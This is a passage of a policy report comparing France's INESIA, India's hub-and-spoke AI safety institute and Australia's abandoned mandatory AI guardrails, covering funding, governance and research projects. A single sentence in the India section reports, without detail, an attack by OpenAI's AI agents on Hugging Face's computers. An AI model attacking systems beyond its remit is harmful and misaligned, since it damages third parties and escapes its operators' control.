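The purpose of Inria's €13.5 million programme is closer to joint work. Inria is running it as the state's "programme agency" for digital research, a role in which it organises research well beyond its own laboratories. In its notice, LaLIST describes the programme as a scientific roadmap for evaluating and securing AI. Such research can produce better tests, but INESIA also needs people who can run existing tests at short notice if it is to tell a minister whether a model released last week is dangerous.

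Research programmes are also temporary. The Cour des comptes argued that France should move AI research away from repeated calls for projects and give universities and research bodies funding they could plan around for several years. Evaluation needs such funding more than most fields because tests become less useful when models learn the answers or all score near the maximum, and someone has to keep replacing them after the original grant runs out.

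On 7 December 2026, just over 22 months after its announcement, INESIA published its first set of work. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) presented the release as part of France's attempt to gain influence in AI safety despite being far behind the United States and China in building models. That is a sensible aim, since a good test is useful to foreign institutes even if it doesn't come from a leading AI power. Success depends on publishing enough about the method for others to repeat it, which may be difficult for an institute under a security secretariat.

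Publication also matters because the government wants INESIA to build public trust. A survey cited in the audit court's review found that 64% of people in France felt negatively about AI, compared with 54% in Germany and 50% in Italy. Some of that distrust has little to do with whether AI systems are secure or accurate. In the same review, 59% of respondents feared that AI would threaten their job, while only 17% expected it to make their work easier and more interesting. Better testing that might reassure a patient about a medical system will not reassure someone who expects a reliable system to replace them.

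### What the auditors and parliament have said

In November 2025 the audit court briefly criticised INESIA, listing it among several initiatives that the government still had to put into practice. The court also asked for an international strategy on trustworthy AI so that France could keep its influence over evaluation, safety and technical standards. It wanted a new central body, the SGIA, to set a clear direction for all AI policy. Such a body could settle disputes between the SGDSN and the DGE, but it would also add another participant to a system that the court already considered complex to manage.

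The court's evidence covers only INESIA's first months. Its auditors did their fieldwork between March and May 2025, held further hearings in September and approved the text in October. They could show that the institute had a slow financial start, but not how well its members worked together afterwards. The court sends its drafts to the ministries concerned before it publishes, so the government had a chance to object, but neither of the report's two annexes (a glossary and a review of earlier recommendations) contains a government reply about INESIA.

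At the hearing in May 2026, neither the deputies nor the SGDSN's officials mentioned INESIA. This is weak evidence of neglect, because the subject was hybrid threats and Romatet-Espagne does not speak for every part of the secretariat. But one deputy, Sabine Thillaye, gave a natural opening to describe the institute when she asked what the SGDSN expected by 2030 in view of developments in AI. Romatet-Espagne talked about foreign states combining several kinds of attack and using intermediaries who were harder to detect, without mentioning AI.

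The same hearing revealed a disagreement that could affect INESIA's research. The SGDSN oversees a scheme that restricts access to sensitive laboratories. France has about 1,500 of these restricted zones, and anyone entering one must first pass a check. Arnaud Saint-Martin, a left-wing deputy, said the zones were turning research institutions such as Inria into "bunkers". He complained that researchers could lose access without a written reason and that the SGDSN was almost acting as a laboratory director.

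Romatet-Espagne replied that the SGDSN did not process the access requests itself, that applicants could appeal, and that the checks led to refusals in only 2% of cases. AI evaluation does need some restrictions, because a laboratory that tests whether a model can help make a biological weapon will hold dangerous answers and should know who can read them. But Inria, INESIA's research partner, recruits abroad and depends on open discussion with researchers in other countries. If the security rules spread from the dangerous tests to evaluation research in general, Inria may find it harder to attract the people it needs.

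### Speed against clear responsibility

A federation was a reasonable choice for France in early 2025. The country already had a cybersecurity agency, a large computing institute and a laboratory that had carried out over 1,500 AI evaluations. A separate institute would have had to hire from these organisations, and might have weakened them before it could do useful work. A federation also let the government start without knowing exactly which kinds of test it would need in five years, because adding or removing a member is easier than redesigning an agency with its own staff and statutes.

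Most of the disadvantages appear when the work becomes difficult. If an important test is late, each member can blame its other duties and the other three members. The two leaders can set priorities, but the staff who run the tests work for the member agencies. A specialist at LNE who spends half the week on INESIA still has a manager at LNE, who may have paying customers waiting.

A developer that lends an unreleased model to a government wants to know who will hold it, who will see the results and who is responsible if it leaks. INESIA cannot sign an agreement on these points, so one of its members or leaders has to sign on behalf of the rest. Lawyers can arrange this, but the developer has to trust several organisations, whereas in Britain it would deal with one.

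France could fix much of this without creating a new agency. It could name one director with authority over the shared work, fund a fixed number of full-time posts at each member, and let a single organisation sign contracts for all four. The SGDSN and the DGE could also agree on when INESIA may publish without their approval. These steps would make the federation less flexible, which was part of its appeal, and members would lose control of a few of their best people.

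Other countries will find the French design difficult to copy, since it was cheap mainly because France had already paid to develop the agencies involved. Building LNE's experience in AI measurement alone had taken more than 15 years. A government without such a laboratory would save little by avoiding a new institute, because it would still have to train the testers.

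## Assigning the work to universities and partners: India's AI Safety Institute

India also wanted to avoid building a testing laboratory from scratch, but it looked outside government for people to do the work. It planned to pay universities, companies and other organisations to do most of the institute's research and testing, with a small office in the national AI programme directing them. Officials call this arrangement "hub and spoke". By October 2026 the government had 13 AI safety research projects in place, although it had apparently not yet formally set up the institute.

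### From consultation to announcement

In late 2024 S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), told a Microsoft event in Bangalore that safety institutes seemed to be "the flavour of the day". Krishnan said India was trying to establish one to understand the subject better. Officials had met the month before to discuss the institute's objectives, budget and framework, according to Security Today's *Indian Govt to launch National AI Safety Institute soon*.

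Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Safety Institute* argued that India could run the first such institute in the Global South and act as a bridge between rich and developing countries in negotiations over safety norms.

The ministry consulted representatives of industry, universities, civil society and international organisations about the institute's scope and operation. On 20 December 2024 Derek O'Brien, an opposition member of the upper house of parliament, asked whether the institute would be an adviser rather than a regulator, and how the government would select its members. The written reply, MeitY's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), listed the achievements of the national AI programme at length and mentioned the consultation, but answered neither question. The ministry probably had not decided whether the institute would be only an adviser, since saying so would have reassured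 the companies that, as Chaudhuri had found, feared another regulator.

Six weeks later, on 30 January 2025, the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the institute, according to NeGD's *Media Interaction on IndiaAI’s safe & secure indigenous AI model* (2025), a notice from the government's e-governance division. France inaugurated INESIA the next day, and the approaching Paris summit may have hurried both governments.

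Vaishnaw placed the institute under "Safe and Trusted AI", one of seven pillars of the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme the cabinet had approved in March 2024. The other six pay for computing power, Indian AI models, datasets, applications, training and start-ups. IndiaAI, which runs the Mission, said it would "incubate" the institute. That suggests the institute might eventually leave, but IndiaAI set no date.

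### How hub and spoke works

IndiaAI opened its call for partners on 9 May 2025 with a deadline of 9 June, which it later extended to 9 July. On paper, the scheme works like this:

1. An organisation sends one application of up to 20 pages, alone or jointly with others. Universities, research bodies, start-ups, companies, trusts and government agencies can all apply.
2. IndiaAI checks whether the applicant qualifies. A university needs an existing laboratory with equipment, project staff and relevant publications. A company must be at least 51% owned by Indian citizens or people of Indian origin, and cannot be a subsidiary of a foreign corporation.
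3. The hub divides the work among the partners it accepts. It considers their expertise, what they have offered to do, the team they propose and the institute's own work plan.
4. Each partner forms an "institute cell", a dedicated team that stays inside the partner organisation and carries out the tasks the hub has assigned.
5. The hub changes those tasks as AI develops.

The call's guidelines, as summarised by the grants website fundsforNGOs, set the ownership rule and the basis for dividing the work. According to TICE News' *India Opens Call for Partners to Build Safe & Trusted AI Ecosystem*, each cell needs at least three technical staff and must be led by an expert with more than ten years' experience in AI.

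Suppose the hub wanted to test whether popular chatbots give dangerous medical advice in Marathi. It could ask a cell at a university in Maharashtra to write the questions with local doctors, and a second cell to repeat the test and check the marking. The hub would need only enough expertise to specify the task and judge the result.

IndiaAI pays through grants-in-aid, money that a government gives an outside body for an agreed purpose. The hub can assign tasks and attach conditions to the money, which gives it more control than the leaders of INESIA have over three of their four members. But it does not employ the people in the cells, and a professor who leads one still has students to teach and papers to publish. A government needs new tests designed and the same tests run on every new version of a model, but usually only the design work can produce a good paper.

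The rule against foreign subsidiaries excludes the Indian research laboratories of companies such as Google and Microsoft. This protects the institute from partners whose parent companies build the models under test, but also excludes some of the country's most experienced AI researchers. Indian developers could still have a conflict of interest, because start-ups can become partners and partners may work in both "AI Product Development" and "Testing & Evaluation". The hub would need a firm rule against letting a company test its own product or a competitor's.

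### Partners, staff and money

The government does not appear to have published a list of the partners it chose, named a director or disclosed how many people work at the hub. In September 2025, two months after the call closed, the National Bureau of Asian Research (2025), an American research organisation, still described the institute as "proposed".

The institute does not seem to have a public budget of its own either. The nearest figure is for the whole Safe and Trusted AI pillar. MeitY's *Steps to Develop Sovereign AI Capabilities* (2025), another written reply to parliament, puts it at Rs 20.46 crore (Rs 204.6 million) over five years, or about $2.3 million at the exchange rate of the time. That five-year total is less than a quarter of the American centre's budget for a single year.

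The Mission has a total budget of Rs 10,371.92 crore. It allocates about 0.2% of this to safety and five times as much to overheads and contingencies. BharatGen is a project at a group of Indian universities to build a large language model for the country's languages. It received Rs 235.16 crore from another government programme, more than 11 times the safety pillar's budget.

If the pillar spent everything on its 13 projects, each would receive about Rs 1.6 crore ($180,000) on average, leaving nothing for the hub or the cells. The comparison with other countries is a little unfair, since Indian salaries are lower and the universities already pay for their laboratories. The Mission also offers researchers subsidised use of its graphics processors, which numbered more than 38,000 by February 2026. The government may also have added money for the institute since the reply to parliament. But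 $2.3 million would not pay for a British-style testing team for a year.

### What the 13 projects do

The Mission chose its safety projects through two open calls, both separate from the call for institute partners. MeitY had already selected eight projects when it replied to O'Brien in December 2024, before the institute was announced. The second call opened on 10 December 2024 and drew more than 400 proposals. IndiaAI picked five of them, according to the government release *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (Press Information Bureau, 7 October 2025).

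| Call | Subject | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| First | Machine unlearning in generative models | IIT Jodhpur |
| First | Synthetic data and training methods to reduce bias | IIT Roorkee |
| First | Bias in health care systems | National Institute of Technology Raipur |
| First | Explainable, privacy-preserving AI for security | DIAT Pune and Mindgraph Technology |
| First | Privacy-preserving machine learning | IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad and the Telecommunication Engineering Center |
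| First | Tools to assess whether a model is fair | IIIT Delhi and the Telecommunication Engineering Center |
| First | ParakhAI, an open-source toolkit for auditing algorithms | Civic Data Labs |
| First | Track-LLM, on transparency and risk in language models | Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham and the Telecommunication Engineering Center |
| Second | Saakshya, a deepfake detection system | IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras |
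| Second | AI Vishleshak, to detect audio-visual deepfakes and forged signatures | IIT Mandi and the forensic service of Himachal Pradesh |
| Second | Real-time detection of voice deepfakes | IIT Kharagpur |
| Second | Gender bias in language models for agriculture | Digital Futures Lab and Karya |
| Second | Anvil, a tool for attacking generative AI to find its weaknesses | Globals ITES and IIIT Dharwad |

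The IITs are India's leading public engineering universities, and the IIITs specialise in information technology.

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. A developer might need to do this after finding private medical records in the training data. The reliable way is to delete the records and retrain the model from scratch, which is far too expensive to do for every complaint.

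A cheaper method adjusts the existing model. Training normally reduces the model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts the data. To unlearn something, researchers can instead search for model settings that minimise

*L*(keep) − λ × *L*(forget)

where *L*(keep) is the loss on data the model should still handle well, *L*(forget) is the loss on the data to remove, and λ sets how strongly to push the model away from it. If λ is too low, a clever prompt can still bring the records out. If it is too high, the model loses abilities that have nothing to do with the records, because the loss on the unwanted data can rise without limit.

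IIT Jodhpur's project deals with this trade-off. According to a Press Information Bureau project list, it aims to achieve unlearning in open-source generative models with as little damage as possible to overall performance. Open-source models make this harder because people who downloaded the original still have it, and others may be able to retrain the new version to restore what was removed.

IIT Kharagpur's voice project tackles fraud in which a criminal clones the voice of a relative or a bank official. Voice-clone detectors usually turn a recording into a map of its frequencies over time and use a classifier trained to find traces that speech generators leave behind. Real-time detection is harder because the detector may have only a few seconds of speech, and the telephone line has already removed much of the detail. A detector trained mostly on English may also mistake an unfamiliar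 accent, or switching between Hindi and English, for a sign of forgery.

Even a detector that seems accurate may be of little use if fraud is rare. If one call in a thousand is fake, a detector that catches 95% of fake voices and wrongly flags 5% of real ones will flag about 50 genuine callers for each fraudster it catches. A bank could use those warnings to ask callers for a second proof of identity, but not to block them. The project therefore needs to report false alarms as well as successes, from tests on Indian telephone calls rather than studio recordings.

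Of the three projects, the agricultural one is the most specific to India. Digital Futures Lab, a research group, and Karya, which pays people in rural India to produce language data, plan to build public resources for measuring gender bias in language models that deal with farming. A simple way to measure this bias is to ask a model the same question twice, once as a man and once as a woman, and have farming experts score both answers without knowing which was given to the man and which to the woman. If the model recommends tractor loans to men and kitchen gardens to women across hundreds of such pairs, it is probably biased.

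Hindi makes this easier to miss. Many Hindi verb forms change with the speaker's gender, so a woman who asks about fertiliser may reveal her gender without mentioning it. If an American laboratory wrote a test in English and translated it by machine, the questions could easily have the wrong verb forms. Some differences between the answers are correct, for instance where a state offers a subsidy only to women, so scorers have to know the local schemes to tell these differences from prejudice.

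Several teams include an organisation that could use the results. The Telecommunication Engineering Center, a government standards body that takes part in three projects, could turn a method for assessing fairness into a standard. The forensic service of Himachal Pradesh examines evidence for the police and can tell IIT Mandi whether its deepfake detector works on real case material. Spreading the work has an advantage here, since a central laboratory in Delhi might not have found either partner.

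The projects also cover a narrow range of subjects. Three of the five winners of the second call are about deepfakes, and none falls under the call's themes of watermarking, ethical frameworks or risk assessment. None of the 13 projects is described as testing whether a frontier model can help build a weapon, carry out a long cyberattack or escape its operators' control. Anvil comes closest because it involves breaking into generative AI systems, which is a way to test their safeguards.

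All of this work belongs to the Mission. The institute may later take over the projects, use their tools or pay for extensions, but crediting it with them now would be like crediting INESIA with LNE's evaluations from before 2025.

### The governance guidelines and the 2026 summit

The government settled O'Brien's question in November 2025, when it published Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues' *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). The committee that wrote them, chaired by IIT Madras computer scientist Balaraman Ravindran, recommended that the institute advise and test while existing regulators, such as the central bank, continue to enforce the law in their own fields. The committee thought India did not need a separate AI law for the time being.

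The committee proposed a long list of jobs for the institute:

- test AI systems for risks, and advise policymakers and companies
- draft standards, metrics and testing methods together with regulators
- issue guidance on how existing laws apply to AI
- forecast the effects of AI on work, privacy and competition
- promote safety tools and train people to use them
- represent India in international forums, including the Network, of which it is not a member
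- give the government's new AI policy bodies risk assessments and updates on whether companies are complying

The guidance and the compliance updates will interest companies most. Neither is binding, but the committee wanted some voluntary measures to become compulsory as the industry matures.

The committee said the institute should have a dedicated secretariat for research, drafting and training, and asked the government to give the institute "adequate resources". Abhishek Singh, then chief executive of IndiaAI, sat on the committee, so the request came partly from the agency that was setting up the institute.

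India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Ravindran chaired the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI, which held a preparatory meeting at IIT Madras in December 2025, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025). The government also issued a summary of the guidelines for the summit, Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026). The summary gives the institute the role of "technical validation and safety research" and repeats the request for resources, but adds no task, budget or deadline.

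The policy bodies that the institute is supposed to advise were set up faster than the institute itself. By April 2026 the government had created a ministerial group on AI governance and a committee of experts to support it. The drafting committee had wanted the government's principal scientific adviser to chair the group and had suggested including the central bank, the competition authority and other regulators. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* reported that the government instead made the minister for electronics and information technology the chair and left the regulators out, which raised questions about how complete the system was. The ministry's top civil servant chairs the expert committee, whose members include three industry associations.

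As a result, the ministry that hosts the institute also leads both bodies that would receive its findings. Regulators can act on a bad result, but they would have to learn about it another way. Publishing every evaluation by default would be the simplest protection.

### Whether the institute is running

Official descriptions differ on whether the institute already existed. IndiaAI wrote in its May 2025 call that the institute "has been established", and Ravindran's committee called it "recently established" that November. The February 2026 summary, however, lists it among the new institutions that the committee recommended creating. A month later, New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, reported that the institute was already working with universities, start-ups, industry and government bodies.

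Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of the IndiaAI Mission, told a technology congress in New Delhi on 7 October 2026 that 13 projects were in place, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). He said the Mission intended to add more "following the formal constitution" of the institute. The phrase could mean that the institute had already been formally constituted, but it reads more naturally as a plan. A week earlier, the Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) had argued that India still needed one.

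These accounts are consistent if the institute is, for now, a label for part of IndiaAI's work. Officials can truthfully say it exists, because the minister announced it and a call went out in its name. But it may still lack the director, staff and formal order that would let outsiders deal with it as an organisation, which would also explain why it does not appear to have published its own evaluation, draft standard or benchmark.

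Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur who spoke at the same congress, complained that India had "not been able to produce a single AI safety benchmark till date". This was a harsh criticism of a programme whose main purpose is to develop Indian tools and tests, and Vatsa's own university leads two of the 13 projects. Timing may partly explain the lack of benchmarks. The gender bias project, which is meant to produce one, had been under way for a year at most, and collecting good data in several languages is slow.

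Meanwhile the government's attention has moved towards frontier models, which its projects do not cover. In September 2026 ministry sources were still contrasting India's focus on useful applications with foreign worries about frontier models, according to Rediff's *India Prioritises People-Centric AI Amidst Global Pause Calls* (2026). Two weeks later Shrivastava said India urgently needed regulation and guardrails, citing Anthropic's Mythos model and an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on the computers of the AI platform Hugging Face. On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI within a month. It had not appeared by 6 December, when the ministry blamed the delay on developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). A working institute could have helped the ministry interpret those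 developments.

### Which kinds of testing suit this design

A hub-and-spoke structure is a good way to test how AI behaves in a country with hundreds of languages. No single laboratory could employ native speakers of all of them, along with farmers, doctors and police examiners who can recognize a harmful answer. Universities across India have such people nearby. The universities can also test downloadable models, which Indian developers often build on, without asking the companies that released them for permission.

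The design is much less suited to testing for dangerous capabilities. The British simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network needed specialists, a lot of computing power and tight control over what the model could reach. A cell with a leader and three technical staff could contribute one part of such a test but would struggle to build and run all of it. If the hub spread the parts among five universities, each would need secure computers, vetted staff and the developer's trust.

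As with France's INESIA, the hub and the cells could blame each other for a failed test. But INESIA's members are permanent public agencies with known heads, while an Indian cell may last only as long as its grant. A university that hopes for another grant also has a reason not to embarrass the ministry.

India could keep the partners for local testing and give the hub its own small team for frontier models, with one secure laboratory and a named director. The secretariat that Ravindran's committee proposed would suit that team, although the committee intended it for researchers, drafters and trainers. Ten frontier-model specialists would probably use up the safety pillar's entire five-year budget within a few years. The government would first have to find more money, which is mostly a question of priorities within a programme of more than Rs 10,000 crore.

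## Choosing between binding rules and an institute: Australia's path from 2023 to 2025

India's drafting committee decided that the country did not need a separate AI law for now. Australia's government took a similar position on 2 December 2025, after spending nearly two years preparing binding rules for high-risk AI. It had announced its AI safety institute one week earlier.

### From public consultation to proposed rules

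The Australian government had been consulting on AI regulation since March 2022, according to a ministerial briefing that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released. The consultation that led to the proposed rules opened on 1 June 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*. That was six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The consultation drew over 500 submissions, more than a fifth of them from individuals. The department's *Australian Government's interim response to safe and responsible AI consultation* reports that respondents wanted more protection against high-risk uses of AI and unforeseen risks from frontier models.

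In that interim response, published on 17 January 2024, the government accepted that existing laws did not deal adequately with the risks. According to the law firm Mallesons' summary, *Australian Government Interim Response on the regulation of AI*, it would regulate AI instead of relying only on voluntary commitments. In *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*, the industry and science minister, Husic, said the government was considering "mandatory guardrails" for high-risk settings, through either changes to existing laws or new ones. Most low-risk uses would continue much as before.

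On 5 September 2024, Husic published a proposals paper on the mandatory guardrails and a Voluntary AI Safety Standard. The standard closely matched the guardrails, according to Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Australia releases proposed mandatory guardrails for AI regulation*, so a company that followed it would be preparing for the law. In *Press conference on AI guardrails policy*, Husic cited a survey in which about 80% of businesses believed they were doing the right thing on AI, but fewer than a third followed best practice.

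### What the guardrails required and when they applied

In the proposals paper, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), officials set out ten duties for organisations that develop or deploy high-risk AI:

1. Set up and publish a process that makes clear who is accountable for what.
2. Identify risks and reduce them.
3. Secure the system, and check the quality and origin of its data.
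4. Test the system before release and monitor it afterwards.
5. Make sure people can oversee the system and step in.
6. Tell people when AI helps make a decision about them, when they are talking to an AI system and when AI has produced content.
7. Give people a way to challenge the system's use or results.
8. Share information about risks with other companies in the supply chain.
9. Keep records that outsiders can check.
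10. Carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the guardrails.

A system could count as high-risk because of its use. The company would have to consider possible harm to a person's rights, health, safety or legal position, to groups such as First Nations communities, and to the economy, society, environment or rule of law. It would then weigh how severe and widespread the harm might be.

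The EU and Canada had drawn up lists of high-risk uses instead. With a list, a company can quickly see whether the rules apply to it, but the list may cover harmless software and miss uses that nobody had thought of. Principles work better for new uses, but each company has to classify its own product and has a financial reason to call it low-risk. The department preferred principles but asked respondents whether they wanted a list.

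The department also proposed applying the guardrails to every general-purpose model, because nobody can foresee all the ways people will use one. It defined a general-purpose model as any model that people could use or adapt for a variety of purposes. Read literally, that definition includes a small model running on a laptop as well as a frontier model. The department asked whether to use a narrower test, such as covering only models trained with more than 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ calculations.

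### What would have changed for a hiring tool

Officials gave an automated CV scanner as an example of a high-risk system because it can keep people out of work and discriminate against whole groups. They pointed out that Amazon had abandoned a hiring program that favoured men. Software that fills in payroll forms from timesheets would probably not be high-risk.

Suppose a software company sells a supermarket chain a tool that ranks job applicants. The software company is the developer and the chain is the deployer.

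| Stage | Software company | Supermarket chain |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Trace the training data, look for bias in it, test the tool and complete a conformity assessment | Decide who oversees the tool and train them to judge its rankings |
| Handover | Explain what the tool can do, where it fails and what the risks are | Follow the instructions and manage the risks of using it for these jobs |
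| In use | Monitor and improve the tool, using the chain's feedback | Tell applicants that AI is involved, watch for new risks and report failures to the developer |
| An applicant complains | Have technical records ready for the authorities | Run a complaints process and keep records of how it used the tool |
| The chain retrains the tool on its own past hires | Give the chain the information it needs about the original model | Check the new data for bias and arrange a new conformity assessment |

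Discrimination in hiring is already unlawful in Australia, but a rejected applicant has to find out that software ranked the applications and then show that it treated some people worse because of, for example, their sex. The department acknowledged these difficulties. It also found that many existing laws place duties on the company using an AI system rather than the company that built it, so an employer could be responsible for a fault it could not detect or fix.

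The guardrails would have made such faults easier to find but not guaranteed a fair tool. The department had not decided whether developers could carry out their own conformity assessments, which would be cheaper than an outside check but easier to fudge. When journalists asked whether companies that broke the rules would face fines and whether the rules would apply to overseas companies, Husic left both questions to the consultation.

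### Three ways to make the guardrails law

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources offered three options:

- **Change existing laws one at a time.** Regulators would add the guardrails to rules they already enforced. Companies would deal with familiar authorities, but the work would be slow and different industries could end up with different duties. A regulator could demand checks before release only if its law already allowed this.
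- **Pass a framework law.** One act would define high-risk AI and the guardrails, giving every regulator the same wording. The guardrails would bind nobody until parliament amended other laws to refer to them.
- **Pass an Australian AI Act.** The act would place duties directly on developers and deployers, and an independent regulator would enforce them where no other authority did. This would cover the most ground, but would take time and money and could duplicate existing rules. Officials suggested exempting products that already faced similar checks, such as medical software.

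The consultation closed on 4 October 2024, and the government had published 275 submissions by the middle of that month, according to *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024). *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024), by the consumer group ACCAN, called for an AI Act and a well-funded independent regulator. In *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, thirteen academics (Angus, Bailo and colleagues, 2024) agreed with the government that neither the existing laws nor the systems for enforcing them were fit for purpose.

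Industry was more cautious, though two of its main associations did not reject regulation outright. In its *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024), the Australian Information Industry Association, which represents technology companies, supported clear rules based on risk, provided they stayed flexible. Ai Group (2024), an employers' association, feared that the proposals would overburden small and medium-sized firms. The objection is fair, because a ten-person company would have to understand the same ten duties as a bank. The department had already suggested letting smaller firms keep simpler records.

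ASIC (2024), the corporate regulator, gave the most telling support for mandatory rules to prevent harm. It acknowledged that existing laws probably had gaps, particularly while companies were still developing a system. The government would later rely on regulators like ASIC to manage AI under their existing powers.

### The promise to found an institute

While the guardrails were under discussion, Australia had yet to fulfil an international commitment to found an institute. It had signed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023 and made the commitment at the Seoul summit in May 2024. It announced the institute 18 months after Seoul and just over two years after Bletchley. South Korea announced its own institute in the same month as the Seoul summit and opened it within six months.

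The guardrails probably contributed to the delay, since the same department was responsible for them and the institute. Husic spoke about Bletchley when he launched the guardrail proposals in September 2024, but he did not announce an institute. The minister also changed in May 2025, when Tim Ayres replaced Husic after an election.

In the meantime, the Business Council of Australia and the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering both called for an institute, according to Information Age, and Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, said Australia "desperately" needed one. Alexander Saeri and Michael Noetel, who later commented on the new institute's needs, helped conduct a 2024 survey of Australians about AI risks. The department's proposals paper cited it as evidence that the public expected governments to keep AI safe.

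Some advocates also wanted the guardrails to address extreme risks. *Mandatory Guardrails*, a commentary on the consultation, welcomed the department's acknowledgement that AI could cause catastrophic harm, for instance through its use in weapons. It judged the department's paper much more mature than the 2023 discussion paper.

The institute was politically easier than the guardrails because it imposed no obligations on companies. Business lobbies could support it as a source of expertise, and safety campaigners as a way to spot dangerous models. When the institute was announced, Walsh responded with "Bravo!", and Greg Sadler of the advocacy group Australians for AI Safety said it would give the country the technical expertise to understand advanced AI. The Australian Council of Trade Unions, which was campaigning for workers to share in the benefits of AI, also welcomed it.

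Alex Hawke, the opposition's spokesman on industry, said the institute did not make up for the government's "dithering". He complained of mixed messages because Husic was still publicly calling for an AI Act, and warned that AI could become a "trojan horse" for union interference in business.

### The Productivity Commission's advice

The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, made the strongest official case against the guardrails. Treasurer Jim Chalmers had asked it in December 2024 to recommend reforms to raise productivity, according to the terms of reference in its *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025). It published its interim report in August 2025, shortly before Chalmers held a round table on economic reform.

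The commission wanted the government to first identify the harm it was trying to prevent and check whether existing law already dealt with it. If there was a gap, the government should try to adapt the law, preferably with a rule that applied to any technology. AI-specific regulation would be a "last resort", a phrase quoted in Capital Brief's *Productivity Commission calls for light touch regulation on AI*. The commission also wanted work on the guardrails to pause until these reviews were complete, as Allens' *Harnessing AI and data through a new regulatory blueprint* (2025) explained.

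Reviewing existing laws first is sensible if the reviews are quick and the harms in the meantime are small. It would also prevent some waste. For example, if discrimination law could require every employer to explain how it selects candidates, the same rule would cover both a CV scanner and a biased manager. The Law Council of Australia's *Harnessing data and digital technology* supported the reviews as a way to find where existing laws fell short.

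*Making AI safe, responsible and productive for Australia*, an article in The Policymaker, objected that waiting would expose people to significant harm while companies introduced AI in critical fields. The media union MEAA's *Submission to the Productivity Commission Interim Report* (2025) questioned the goal of higher productivity itself, doubting that it would still lead to higher wages.

The commission and its critics also disagreed about how much the government already knew. The department had spent a year collecting evidence and had described several kinds of legal gap, including weak remedies and missing duties for developers, but only in general terms. Showing that a particular law fails to protect a particular job applicant takes a more detailed review. The government had only begun such reviews in health care, consumer protection and copyright, with A$4.2 million from its 2024–25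 budget.

By 20 August 2025, the government was moving to drop plans for an AI Act and Labor MPs had split over the issue, according to Startup Daily (2025). In October the National AI Centre issued new voluntary guidance with six practices, which effectively replaced the 2024 safety standard, according to MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan*. The standard had been a way to prepare for the guardrails, so its replacement was an early sign that the government would not introduce them.

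### The National AI Plan

The government published its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. The plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, made existing laws the foundation for managing AI risks and left regulators responsible for harms in their own fields. The new institute would support regulators with testing and advice. The government said it "will not hesitate to intervene" if bad actors or broader harms required more regulation.

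The plan included some action on particular harms. The government was considering further restrictions on "nudify" apps, which create fake naked images of real people, and had refused to create a copyright exception that would let AI companies copy protected works for training. The plan also cited a Treasury review, which found that buyers of AI products had the same strong consumer protections as buyers of other goods. This finding supports the case for relying on existing law, but it covers only buyers, not others affected by AI products, such as job applicants assessed by a hiring tool.

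In *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, legal researchers Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called the end of the guardrails a "major reversal". Christine Parker and Jake Goldenfein had signed the academics' submission in 2024, when they and the government agreed that the law was inadequate. Digital Rights Watch's *Media Release* (2025) accused the government of giving in to large technology companies and again called for separate AI legislation. The law firm Gadens noted another complaint that the government was relying on laws it had not finished reforming. The Privacy Act, one of the most important of these laws for AI, had been under review for years.

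*Tim Ayres' early Christmas present for the unions*, by the opposition's Alex Hawke, praised the government for avoiding an AI Act, which Hawke said would have slowed productivity. Hawke objected, however, to the role of unions. The government had promised in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025) to bring unions and businesses together on issues such as AI skills and training.

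### Why the government changed its mind

The pace of AI development was one of the government's main arguments against new rules, which Charlton had warned would soon be out of date. In 2024 the department had cited the same pace in support of the guardrails, quoting a warning in an international scientific report that gaps are very difficult to repair after harm appears, because the repair may be outdated by the time it takes effect. The department proposed to write broad duties, such as testing a system and monitoring it after release, and to update the details as technology changed.

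The government had also changed its view of what would encourage AI use. Husic had argued that binding rules would increase adoption by building public trust, but by late 2025 the government was giving more weight to investment. Gadens reported that many people feared new AI laws would deter foreign investors and hold back innovation. Both effects could be real, since a bank may buy more AI if the rules are clear, while a foreign developer may delay releasing a product in a small market with its own requirements.

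Husic has reportedly given a third explanation, that the government "blinked" to avoid provoking US President Donald Trump. The source is PulseAugur's *Australia shelves AI safety rules to avoid provoking US*, an AI-written summary of a social media post about a news story. The explanation is plausible because most of the frontier AI companies that the guardrails would have affected are American, and Australia was preparing a technology agreement with the United States. But the Productivity Commission had also given the government a domestic reason to stop, and both reasons may have contributed.

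### Whether the institute replaced the guardrails

Australia promised the institute four months before publishing the guardrails proposals, and for a time the government was committed to the institute while also developing binding rules. The institute became the centre of the government's approach only after the government dropped the rules. Under the plan, regulators report gaps in the law to the institute, so it will collect some of the evidence that the commission wanted before any new regulation.

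The institute, however, cannot impose legal duties as the guardrails would have. Even if it found bias in the supermarket's hiring tool, no general AI-specific law would require the chain to tell applicants about the tool or the software company to test it for bias. A small public team can examine only a few such products, whereas the guardrails would have required every developer of a high-risk system to test its own.

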